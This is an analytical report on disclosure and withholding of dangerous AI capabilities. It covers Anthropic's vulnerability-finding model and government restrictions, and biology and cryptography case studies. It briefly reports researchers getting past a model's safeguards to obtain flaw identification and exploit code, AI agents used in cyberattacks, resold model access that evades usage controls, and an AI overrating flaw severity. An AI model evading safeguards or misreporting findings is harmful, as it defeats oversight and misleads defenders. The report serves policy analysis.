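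Schneier's comparison with other models is right in one respect. Anthropic says that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them. Outside tests support the claim about exploitation. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks, and the model scored well ahead of GLM-5.2 when CAISI tested them on building Chrome exploits. Anthropic's case for withholding the model depends mostly on its ability to exploit flaws, since a criminal can do little with a flaw he can't exploit.

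Garrity's second criticism is that Claude overrates severity. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's own figures from May show a similar pattern, with reviewers confirming just 62.4% of Mythos Preview's high or critical ratings. The first announcements of "thousands" of serious flaws therefore exaggerated the danger, though even half of the partners' 10,000 would be many to find in six weeks.

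A finding can also be technically correct but irrelevant to security. The flaw may be in code that no attacker can reach, or it may be an ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received five Mythos findings. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. Correct but irrelevant findings may partly explain why maintainers reject so many, even though Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings reviewed by November were valid.

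*Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic began offering to open-source projects in October. It sends projects that opt in model-written reports that nobody has reviewed. This removes the delay caused by human review but leaves that work to the maintainers. VulnCheck reports that curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the scanner.

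### The organisations left outside

The first group included few organisations from the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware industries, as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges. On 2 June, Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, many of them from these industries. All of them had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. The new organisations from these industries therefore started at least eight weeks after the first partners, although their equipment is among the slowest to repair.

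Anthropic chose organisations by how many people an attack on their software could affect, which for most of the new partners it estimated at over 100 million. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce access, because a repair by a large supplier protects all its customers. But a town's water company isn't protected until its supplier has fixed the flaw and an engineer has installed the update. Anthropic had given or offered access to about 200 organisations when it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools.

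In October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access, which security professionals can apply for. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) cites experts who welcomed faster bug discovery but said that repair remained the bottleneck. A separate programme brought Claude to people who defend industrial machinery. Both programmes came about six months after the announcement, by which time GLM-5.3 was already available to anyone.

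### The June directive

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it still lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release of the model's hacking skills, and that as far as it knew every other developer lacked them too. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. The release is consistent with the earlier statement if Anthropic meant safeguards precise enough to stop attacks while permitting defensive work. Fable 5's safeguards were less selective, and many users complained that they blocked harmless requests.

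Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of people working on this problem in the month before launch. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders time to patch and Anthropic time to improve its own safeguards.

Fable 5 was available for three days. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

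The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, one of Glasswing's launch partners, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and all of them, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration.

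If these tests are right, the directive kept very little from attackers. But the tests are Anthropic's own, and the government didn't publish its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. It also argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every narrow way around its safeguards.

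Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Defenders had also lost access to Mythos 5, and some American organisations got it back only after the government approved their access on 26 June. At the end of the month, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. Anthropic's other models, presumably including Mythos Preview, stayed available throughout, so Glasswing's work didn't have to stop.

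### The request to OpenAI

By late June another company had a comparable model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. A source told Axios that the government had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

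OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. Quartz (2026) reported that the company planned to start with 20 partners and that Altman said the government was approving access customer by customer. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, criticised such restrictions in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). He warned that departing from its strategy of encouraging innovation would put the country at risk.

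CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said that the administration had then given OpenAI its approval. A White House official denied this, saying that companies need no permission and that an executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration.

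The public therefore waited about two weeks longer, which is too short for most software repairs but may be long enough to improve a model's safeguards. Anthropic also had little control over the length of the head start, as GPT-5.6 showed. On 2 June, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI had such a model less than three months after the April announcement. If OpenAI had been less willing to cooperate, the first partners' head start would have ended around the end of June.

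### Attacks since September

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned organisations in the spring to prepare for an unprecedented number of software updates. It advised them to automate updates where possible and to start with internet-connected systems, according to The Record. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

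The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave a similar account at the start of November. He said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. Martin (2026) adds in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC's message had changed. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), three of its specialists described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Developers had built these programs to help organisations test their own defences. The most prominent one, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber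 agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The NCSC said none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers benefited from speed, persistence and low cost. An AI agent can search everything an organisation has online and within minutes find a forgotten password key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks were noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier. It judged that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

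The two November statements may be about different things. Horne's was about the exploitation of software flaws, while the later one covered AI-assisted attacks in general, many of which need only a leaked key or an unprotected connection between systems. VulnCheck's figures are consistent with this. It traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Either the patches worked, or attackers had easier ways in.

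The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models" and partly to people who illegally resell access to hosted ones. The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, which fits the argument that withholding works only until open models catch up. But the agency didn't name the models attackers used, and simpler attacks may not require one as capable as GLM-5.3. The illegal resale also suggests that some attackers had been getting around developers' controls on who can use their models.

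### Did defenders use the time?

Large software makers used their early access well. Mozilla's figures are the clearest evidence, and the record number of patches suggests that many others did too. In the timing model, the delay before Glasswing's partners acted was close to zero, because they had Mythos Preview before the public announcement. Open-source projects were limited by how fast maintainers could fix flaws. Another few months of secrecy would have produced more patches, but it wouldn't have cleared the backlog at the pace maintainers managed between May and November.

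Many ordinary organisations apparently didn't use the time. The victims of the autumn attacks didn't need Mythos Preview to find a forgotten key or turn on two-factor authentication. Anthropic had made its announcement in April, the NCSC had issued a warning in the spring, and in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the US, had warned that AI would transform hacking within months. This is evidence that a public announcement alone won't get the slowest defenders to act. But nobody knows how many other organisations tightened their security and avoided an attack as a result.

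### Would wider access have repaired more?

Wider access to the model probably would not have helped open-source software much. Anthropic had already found more flaws than reviewers could check or maintainers could fix. Thousands more researchers with the model would have sent the same overworked volunteers more reports, many of them duplicates. Wider access could have helped if maintainers had used the model to write and test patches, as many Glasswing partners do, but someone still has to check that each patch doesn't break anything.

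Many companies outside the first 50 that maintain their own code could probably have made good use of the model, since customers patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker public one. The power, water and medical suppliers that joined in June had the strongest case for earlier access because they needed the time most. This supports Saxe's complaint that restrictions mainly hold back defenders, at least for organisations that Anthropic could have vetted in April. But each additional partner would also have increased the risk that the model would leak or that an employee would misuse it.

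Releasing Mythos Preview to everybody in April would have been much riskier. Anthropic's filters weren't ready, and the model could turn newly published patches into exploits. Attackers would have had that ability when Mozilla had only begun its largest round of repairs, about four months before GLM-5.3.

Release with safeguards is harder to judge. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had been on general sale for over two months when Martin reported in September that attacks hadn't risen to match the number of patches. That is mildly reassuring about hosted models with strong filters, and suggests Anthropic could have released one somewhat earlier if the filters had been ready. But attacks by skilled governments might not have been discovered by then, and Martin's report isn't evidence about release without filters.

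More help with repairs might have achieved more than wider access to the model. Anthropic initially offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source groups. Partners can use the free access to write patches as well as find flaws, but it doesn't pay volunteers to review the patches. By June Anthropic had recognised the problem and said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them. The November figures suggest that it hadn't yet shifted enough.

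## Case reports: biology and cryptography, where repair is slow

More money for repairs helps only where somebody can make them quickly. Mozilla can patch a browser flaw and distribute the update within days. A vaccine against a new strain of flu takes months to produce, and replacing the encryption in the world's computers takes years. In such fields, defenders can rarely finish repairs during a short delay before disclosure, and people can remain exposed long after a public warning has reached attackers.

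### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely passes between people. It had infected about 600 people by then, mostly through contact with poultry, and nearly 60% of confirmed patients had died.

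The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. It feared that a terrorist or a hostile state would copy the work. Other critics worried more about an accident, since publication would encourage more laboratories to handle such viruses.

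The researchers and their supporters expected the details to save lives. Health laboratories could look for the same genetic changes in samples from sick birds and people, and vaccine makers could check whether their vaccines would work against a virus with those changes. They also doubted that redaction would hide much. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September, and a skilled virologist who knew the experiment had succeeded could probably work out the rest. In Bostrom's terms, redaction would have reduced the data hazard but left the idea hazard. The dispute also drew worldwide attention to two papers that few people outside the field would otherwise have read.

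In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on this kind of work, later extended to about a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication after a delay, partly because laboratories in dozens of countries would have needed the missing details and nobody had a workable system for deciding who should get them or for keeping them secret afterwards. On 30 March the American board reversed itself after reading revised versions of both papers. It concluded that the details would not immediately enable misuse and might improve surveillance, and it backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

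No known attack or outbreak has resulted from these publications. That is weak evidence that publication was safe, because such an attack would be very rare anyway and a single one could be catastrophic. The benefits are also hard to measure. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control listed genetic changes to watch for in H5N1, and laboratories have checked samples for such changes since the virus spread to American dairy cattle in 2024. But a change that matters in one strain may do little in another, and many countries collect samples too slowly to catch a dangerous virus before it spreads.

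Governments and laboratories used the delay to write rules. Six months was too short to prepare for the virus itself by building better surveillance in poor countries. In March 2012 the American government introduced a policy for reviewing such research before problems arose, and during the moratorium funders and laboratories discussed safety standards. But in 2014, after accidents in government laboratories, the United States stopped funding similar experiments on flu and two other viruses until 2017.

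### A drug-discovery model that looked for poisons

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published a different kind of warning, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Urbina worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company whose AI model proposes new molecules for treating diseases and normally avoids those it predicts will be toxic. A Swiss government laboratory working on protection against chemical weapons had invited the company to speak about how new technologies might be misused, so the researchers made the model favour toxicity instead.

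In under six hours, the model produced some 40,000 candidates that met the researchers' threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers had never considered this use of their software in years of designing drugs.

The researchers made none of these molecules, did not investigate how to make them, and did not publish the list. They did describe the general idea, which was the point of the warning but could also help someone who wanted to do harm. A chemist with that aim might have thought of it alone, though the researchers' own surprise suggests that it was less obvious than it seems in hindsight.

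The figure of 40,000 counts computer predictions, some of which are surely wrong. A poisoner would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance without dying, and spread it, and the nerve agents that governments have known about for decades are already lethal enough. The experiment therefore showed that AI makes it easy to design toxic molecules, but not that difficulty designing them had been stopping anyone.

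Policymakers noticed all the same, and reports on AI risk have repeated the figure ever since. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told agencies to study whether models could help people make chemical and biological weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty banning them, held its first global conference on AI in October 2024. But chatbots had also made the question prominent by 2023, so it is impossible to say how much of this attention the study caused.

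The demonstration brought more attention than protection. Urbina and his colleagues proposed restricting access to such models, training chemistry students in the ethics of misuse, and setting up a hotline for reporting concerns. These measures would depend on thousands of companies and universities, none of which had to adopt any of them. A demonstration without a specific repair leaves people worried and unsure what to do, much as OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 did.

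### AI-redesigned proteins and the companies that sell DNA

Microsoft researchers later found a biological danger that had a specific repair. Laboratories that want to make a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a specialised company. Many of these companies screen each order by comparing it with sequences from known toxins and viruses. AI design tools can change much of a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape and function, so a redesigned toxin may no longer resemble any of the known sequences.

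Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested this on a computer. They used openly available tools to produce more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 dangerous proteins, then ran the sequences through four screening programs, which missed many of them. The team published the results in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after starting.

They modelled what they did in between on coordinated disclosure in software:

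1. They tested the screening programs before telling the public that a weakness might exist.
2. They identified who could repair it and shared the problem confidentially with the screening software's makers, the DNA companies' industry group and American officials.
3. The software makers used the redesigned sequences to develop better detection.
4. The team tested the updated programs, and the makers deployed them.
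5. The team published once the repair was in place, and kept back the material that could help somebody evade screening.

After the repair, the programs caught on average about 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so "most likely to work" is a prediction, and the real share of dangerous sequences that escape could be higher or lower than about 3%. The update also does nothing about DNA companies that don't screen, and when the study appeared, no American federal law required every company to screen.

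Some sequences still got through the repaired programs, and other companies might not have updated, so *Science* agreed to publish the paper without its most sensitive data and code, a step beyond what software researchers usually take. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, holds the withheld material and reviews each request to see it. It sorts the material into tiers by how much harm it could do, with stricter conditions for the riskier tiers, and users must sign an agreement. Microsoft provided money to keep the system running. The bird flu board had wanted a similar arrangement in 2011 but could not set one up in time.

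The private approach was possible partly because only a few companies make the screening software, and the team could contact every company whose software it had tested. Some of those companies' employees co-authored the paper, so the people who understood the flaw could also correct it. The repair was a software update that runs at the DNA company, so each update protected everybody at once, and no hospital or household had to install anything.

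The team also couldn't have solved the problem by withholding a model, since anyone could already download the design tools. Publicizing the gap would have alerted attackers without speeding up companies that were already cooperating. The weak point was that there was no deadline. Two years is a long time to hope that nobody else runs the same test, though the repair was in use before then.

### Mirror life

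Scientists warned about mirror life at least a decade before anyone was likely to be able to create it. Many of life's molecules come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same forms. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, but no one has made a mirror bacterium, which would be built entirely from them.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, unless new evidence showed that they would be safe. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade immune defences in people, animals and plants. The viruses and other organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might not attack them either. A 299-page technical report set out the reasoning. The scientists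 included Nobel laureates and Kate Adamala, a biologist who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

Publicising such a danger could backfire by giving the idea to someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. Most people had never heard of mirror bacteria before the article, which makes this an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. The scientists could reply that researchers had discussed mirror organisms openly for years, mostly as an interesting goal, and that secrecy would have left those researchers working towards it without knowing the risk. Building one would also take many skilled people, years of work and a lot of money, so very few readers of the warning could act on it.

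The early evidence favours restraint. Scientists, funders and ethicists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss limits, and the debate has mainly been about where to set them. Ting Zhu, a chemist in China who makes mirror-image molecules, has objected to limits that would stop research well short of a living cell. These molecules could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A rule against assembling a whole mirror-image bacterium would hinder medicine little, but extending it to every component would hinder medicine much more.

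Restraint is easier with mirror bacteria than with AI models, because no company was about to earn money from them and few people had built careers on them. The agreement hasn't been tested yet. It will matter most in the 2030s, when the work may be cheaper and a researcher who never signed anything may want to try to make one.

### Unreleased models find flaws in encryption

Encryption falls between software and biology in how hard it is to repair, because engineers know how to replace a weak method but need years to do it everywhere. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate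 risk.

The next findings did affect systems in use. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings, and declined to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies had not cracked the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

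The public had learned of the problem three days earlier, on 2 December, from a joint statement by two federal cybersecurity offices and the NSA, which both protects US government communications and breaks foreign codes. The three agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use" and urged industry to upgrade. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed a faster transition the same day.

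The agencies didn't name the affected methods, so outsiders made guesses, which Soghoian (2026) collected in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. One respected programmer inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's advice that the flaw might affect the elliptic curves that secure much of the web. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume both main types of public-key encryption were affected. A former NSA official said people were reading too much into the announcement. Whoever was right, advice specific enough to be useful also helped attackers work out roughly where to look.

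Anthropic added to the confusion by publishing unrelated research on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind the replacement standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presented the NSA's advice as a response to that research. A careful reader could therefore have spent several days worrying about the replacement standards, which officials were asking everybody to adopt. The companies later said that the private findings had nothing to do with the lattice research, and Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

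### Why replacing a standard takes years

Computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key over an open connection and to check digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could break the usual methods, so organisations had begun replacing them with post-quantum cryptography years before the new findings gave them another reason to. The findings don't affect the post-quantum standards.

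| Date | Step in the American timetable |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The standards agency NIST begins choosing replacements |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes the first three standards |
| June 2026 | An executive order accelerates the transition, with a federal deadline of 2030 instead of 2035 |
| October 2026 | NIST's transition report sets milestones of 2030 for agreeing on keys and 2031 for signatures, and disallows the old methods after 2035 |
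| December 2026 | NSA warning; NIST says it will soon publish a faster timetable |
| 1 January 2027 | New equipment for national security systems must use the new methods |

EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives the dates for October. They already looked too late five weeks later, when NIST (2026), in its statement of 3 December, told organisations to speed up "aggressively", starting with their most critical systems.

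Choosing the mathematics took eight years because cryptographers need time to try to break each candidate. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) lists what then has to change to put it into use: the protocols computers use to communicate, software libraries, cryptographic hardware, the infrastructure that issues and checks keys, and the applications that rely on them. These depend on one another. A bank, for example, can't use a new method with a customer whose phone doesn't support it, and it can't switch off the old one until nearly all its customers have changed. Some equipment has the old method built into a chip, so its owner has to buy a new machine. In *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a contributor to a cryptography forum cites NIST's estimate that getting from a standard to full use can take 20 years.

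Some parts of the move to post-quantum cryptography are much faster. Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic it handled already used post-quantum key agreement. Adoption was fast because a few companies control the main browsers and servers and update them automatically. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years later, but the water company with a twenty-year-old controller can't move that quickly.

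Repair also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now, presumably to read them once they can. The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the number of years until the new encryption is in place, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the old one. Some messages will become readable too soon if

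x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital will finish replacing its encryption in four years, and its records must stay private for 20. A record sent just before the change must stay private until 24 years from now. If attackers learn to break the old encryption ten years from now, they will still read records that should be private, even though the hospital will have replaced that encryption six years earlier.

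Withholding therefore has a benefit in cryptography that it lacks for most software flaws. Keeping the attack secret increases z, and each extra year protects some recorded messages that no later repair could protect. But at a steady pace, only 5% of a ten-year migration would be completed during six months of secrecy, and nobody can expect to keep a mathematical idea secret for decades. Two companies independently found weaknesses within the same few months, which is a reason to expect others to follow.

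Migrating too quickly is also risky. Before the deadlines were brought forward, the forum contributor complained that an end date of 2035 would already force organisations to use the first available versions of the new methods, many of which had severe bugs. Soghoian warns that hurried changes can take important systems down. The new methods may also weaken over time. Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in two of the new standards over the long run, although the attack Anthropic published poses no practical threat. Security specialists therefore want systems that let their owners replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. Such systems take longer to put in place but would make the next repair faster.

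### Careful disclosure or slower research

According to VandeHei, the government and the AI companies began private talks in the summer, and officials asked the companies to pause this research. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the results. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused such work, though VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, adds from the Reuters report that Anthropic had held off since October and Google since November, while the NSA was considering security clearances for researchers, limits on what commercial users could do, and a first look at significant findings.

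Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts secrecy about dangerous results but opposes slowing the research that produces them (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop looking for weaknesses, they will learn of them later, perhaps only after an enemy has used them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in continued work on cryptography, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

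The companies' joint statement cites her argument and doesn't mention a pause. The case for pausing is strongest where a result would be easy to steal and nobody could repair the damage quickly. In that situation, a second, more practical attack on the same cipher would add danger, and defenders would learn nothing new from it because they already know they must replace the cipher. But engineers need research on the replacement standards, so that they can learn of any serious flaw before they spend years installing one. A pause on all cryptography research would stop this more useful work along with the more dangerous work.

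Letting the NSA look first raises a further problem. A browser maker has good reason to fix a flaw in its product, but an agency that breaks foreign codes may prefer to use the flaw for a while. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, which nobody can answer without access to classified information. He thinks people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in any decision to keep such a flaw secret. In this case the NSA did warn the public, sooner than the companies had expected.

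### Who could act on a private warning

The five dangers differ in how many people had to do something about them, and in whether those people needed the hazardous details.

| Case | Who could act on a private warning | Did others need the dangerous details to act? |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers | Editors, funders and the laboratories themselves | Yes, health laboratories in many countries |
| Toxic molecules | Hardly anybody with a ready repair | No |
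| DNA screening | A few software makers and their customers | No |
| Mirror life | The few groups working towards it, and their funders | They needed the reasons, but no instructions |
| Encryption | Standards agencies and large technology companies | No, they need only know what to replace |

Private disclosure worked best for DNA screening because the companies that received the details could make the whole repair. Encryption needs a mixture of private details and public instructions. A few experts have to examine the weaknesses to judge how urgent they are, but an engineer at a water company can install a better method without knowing what is wrong with the old one. The government could therefore publish the instruction and keep the explanation secret, although this led to a week of confusion and some well-informed guesses. The bird flu board couldn't do the same, because a laboratory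 can't look for a genetic change without being told what it is. The details had to reach almost everyone who might help.

When safety depends on people declining to build something, the warning has to reach future researchers and the people who fund them, so it has to be public. A private warning about mirror life in 2024 could have reached the scientists then working on it, but not a student who enters the field in 2032 or a university that doesn't know a proposal is dangerous.
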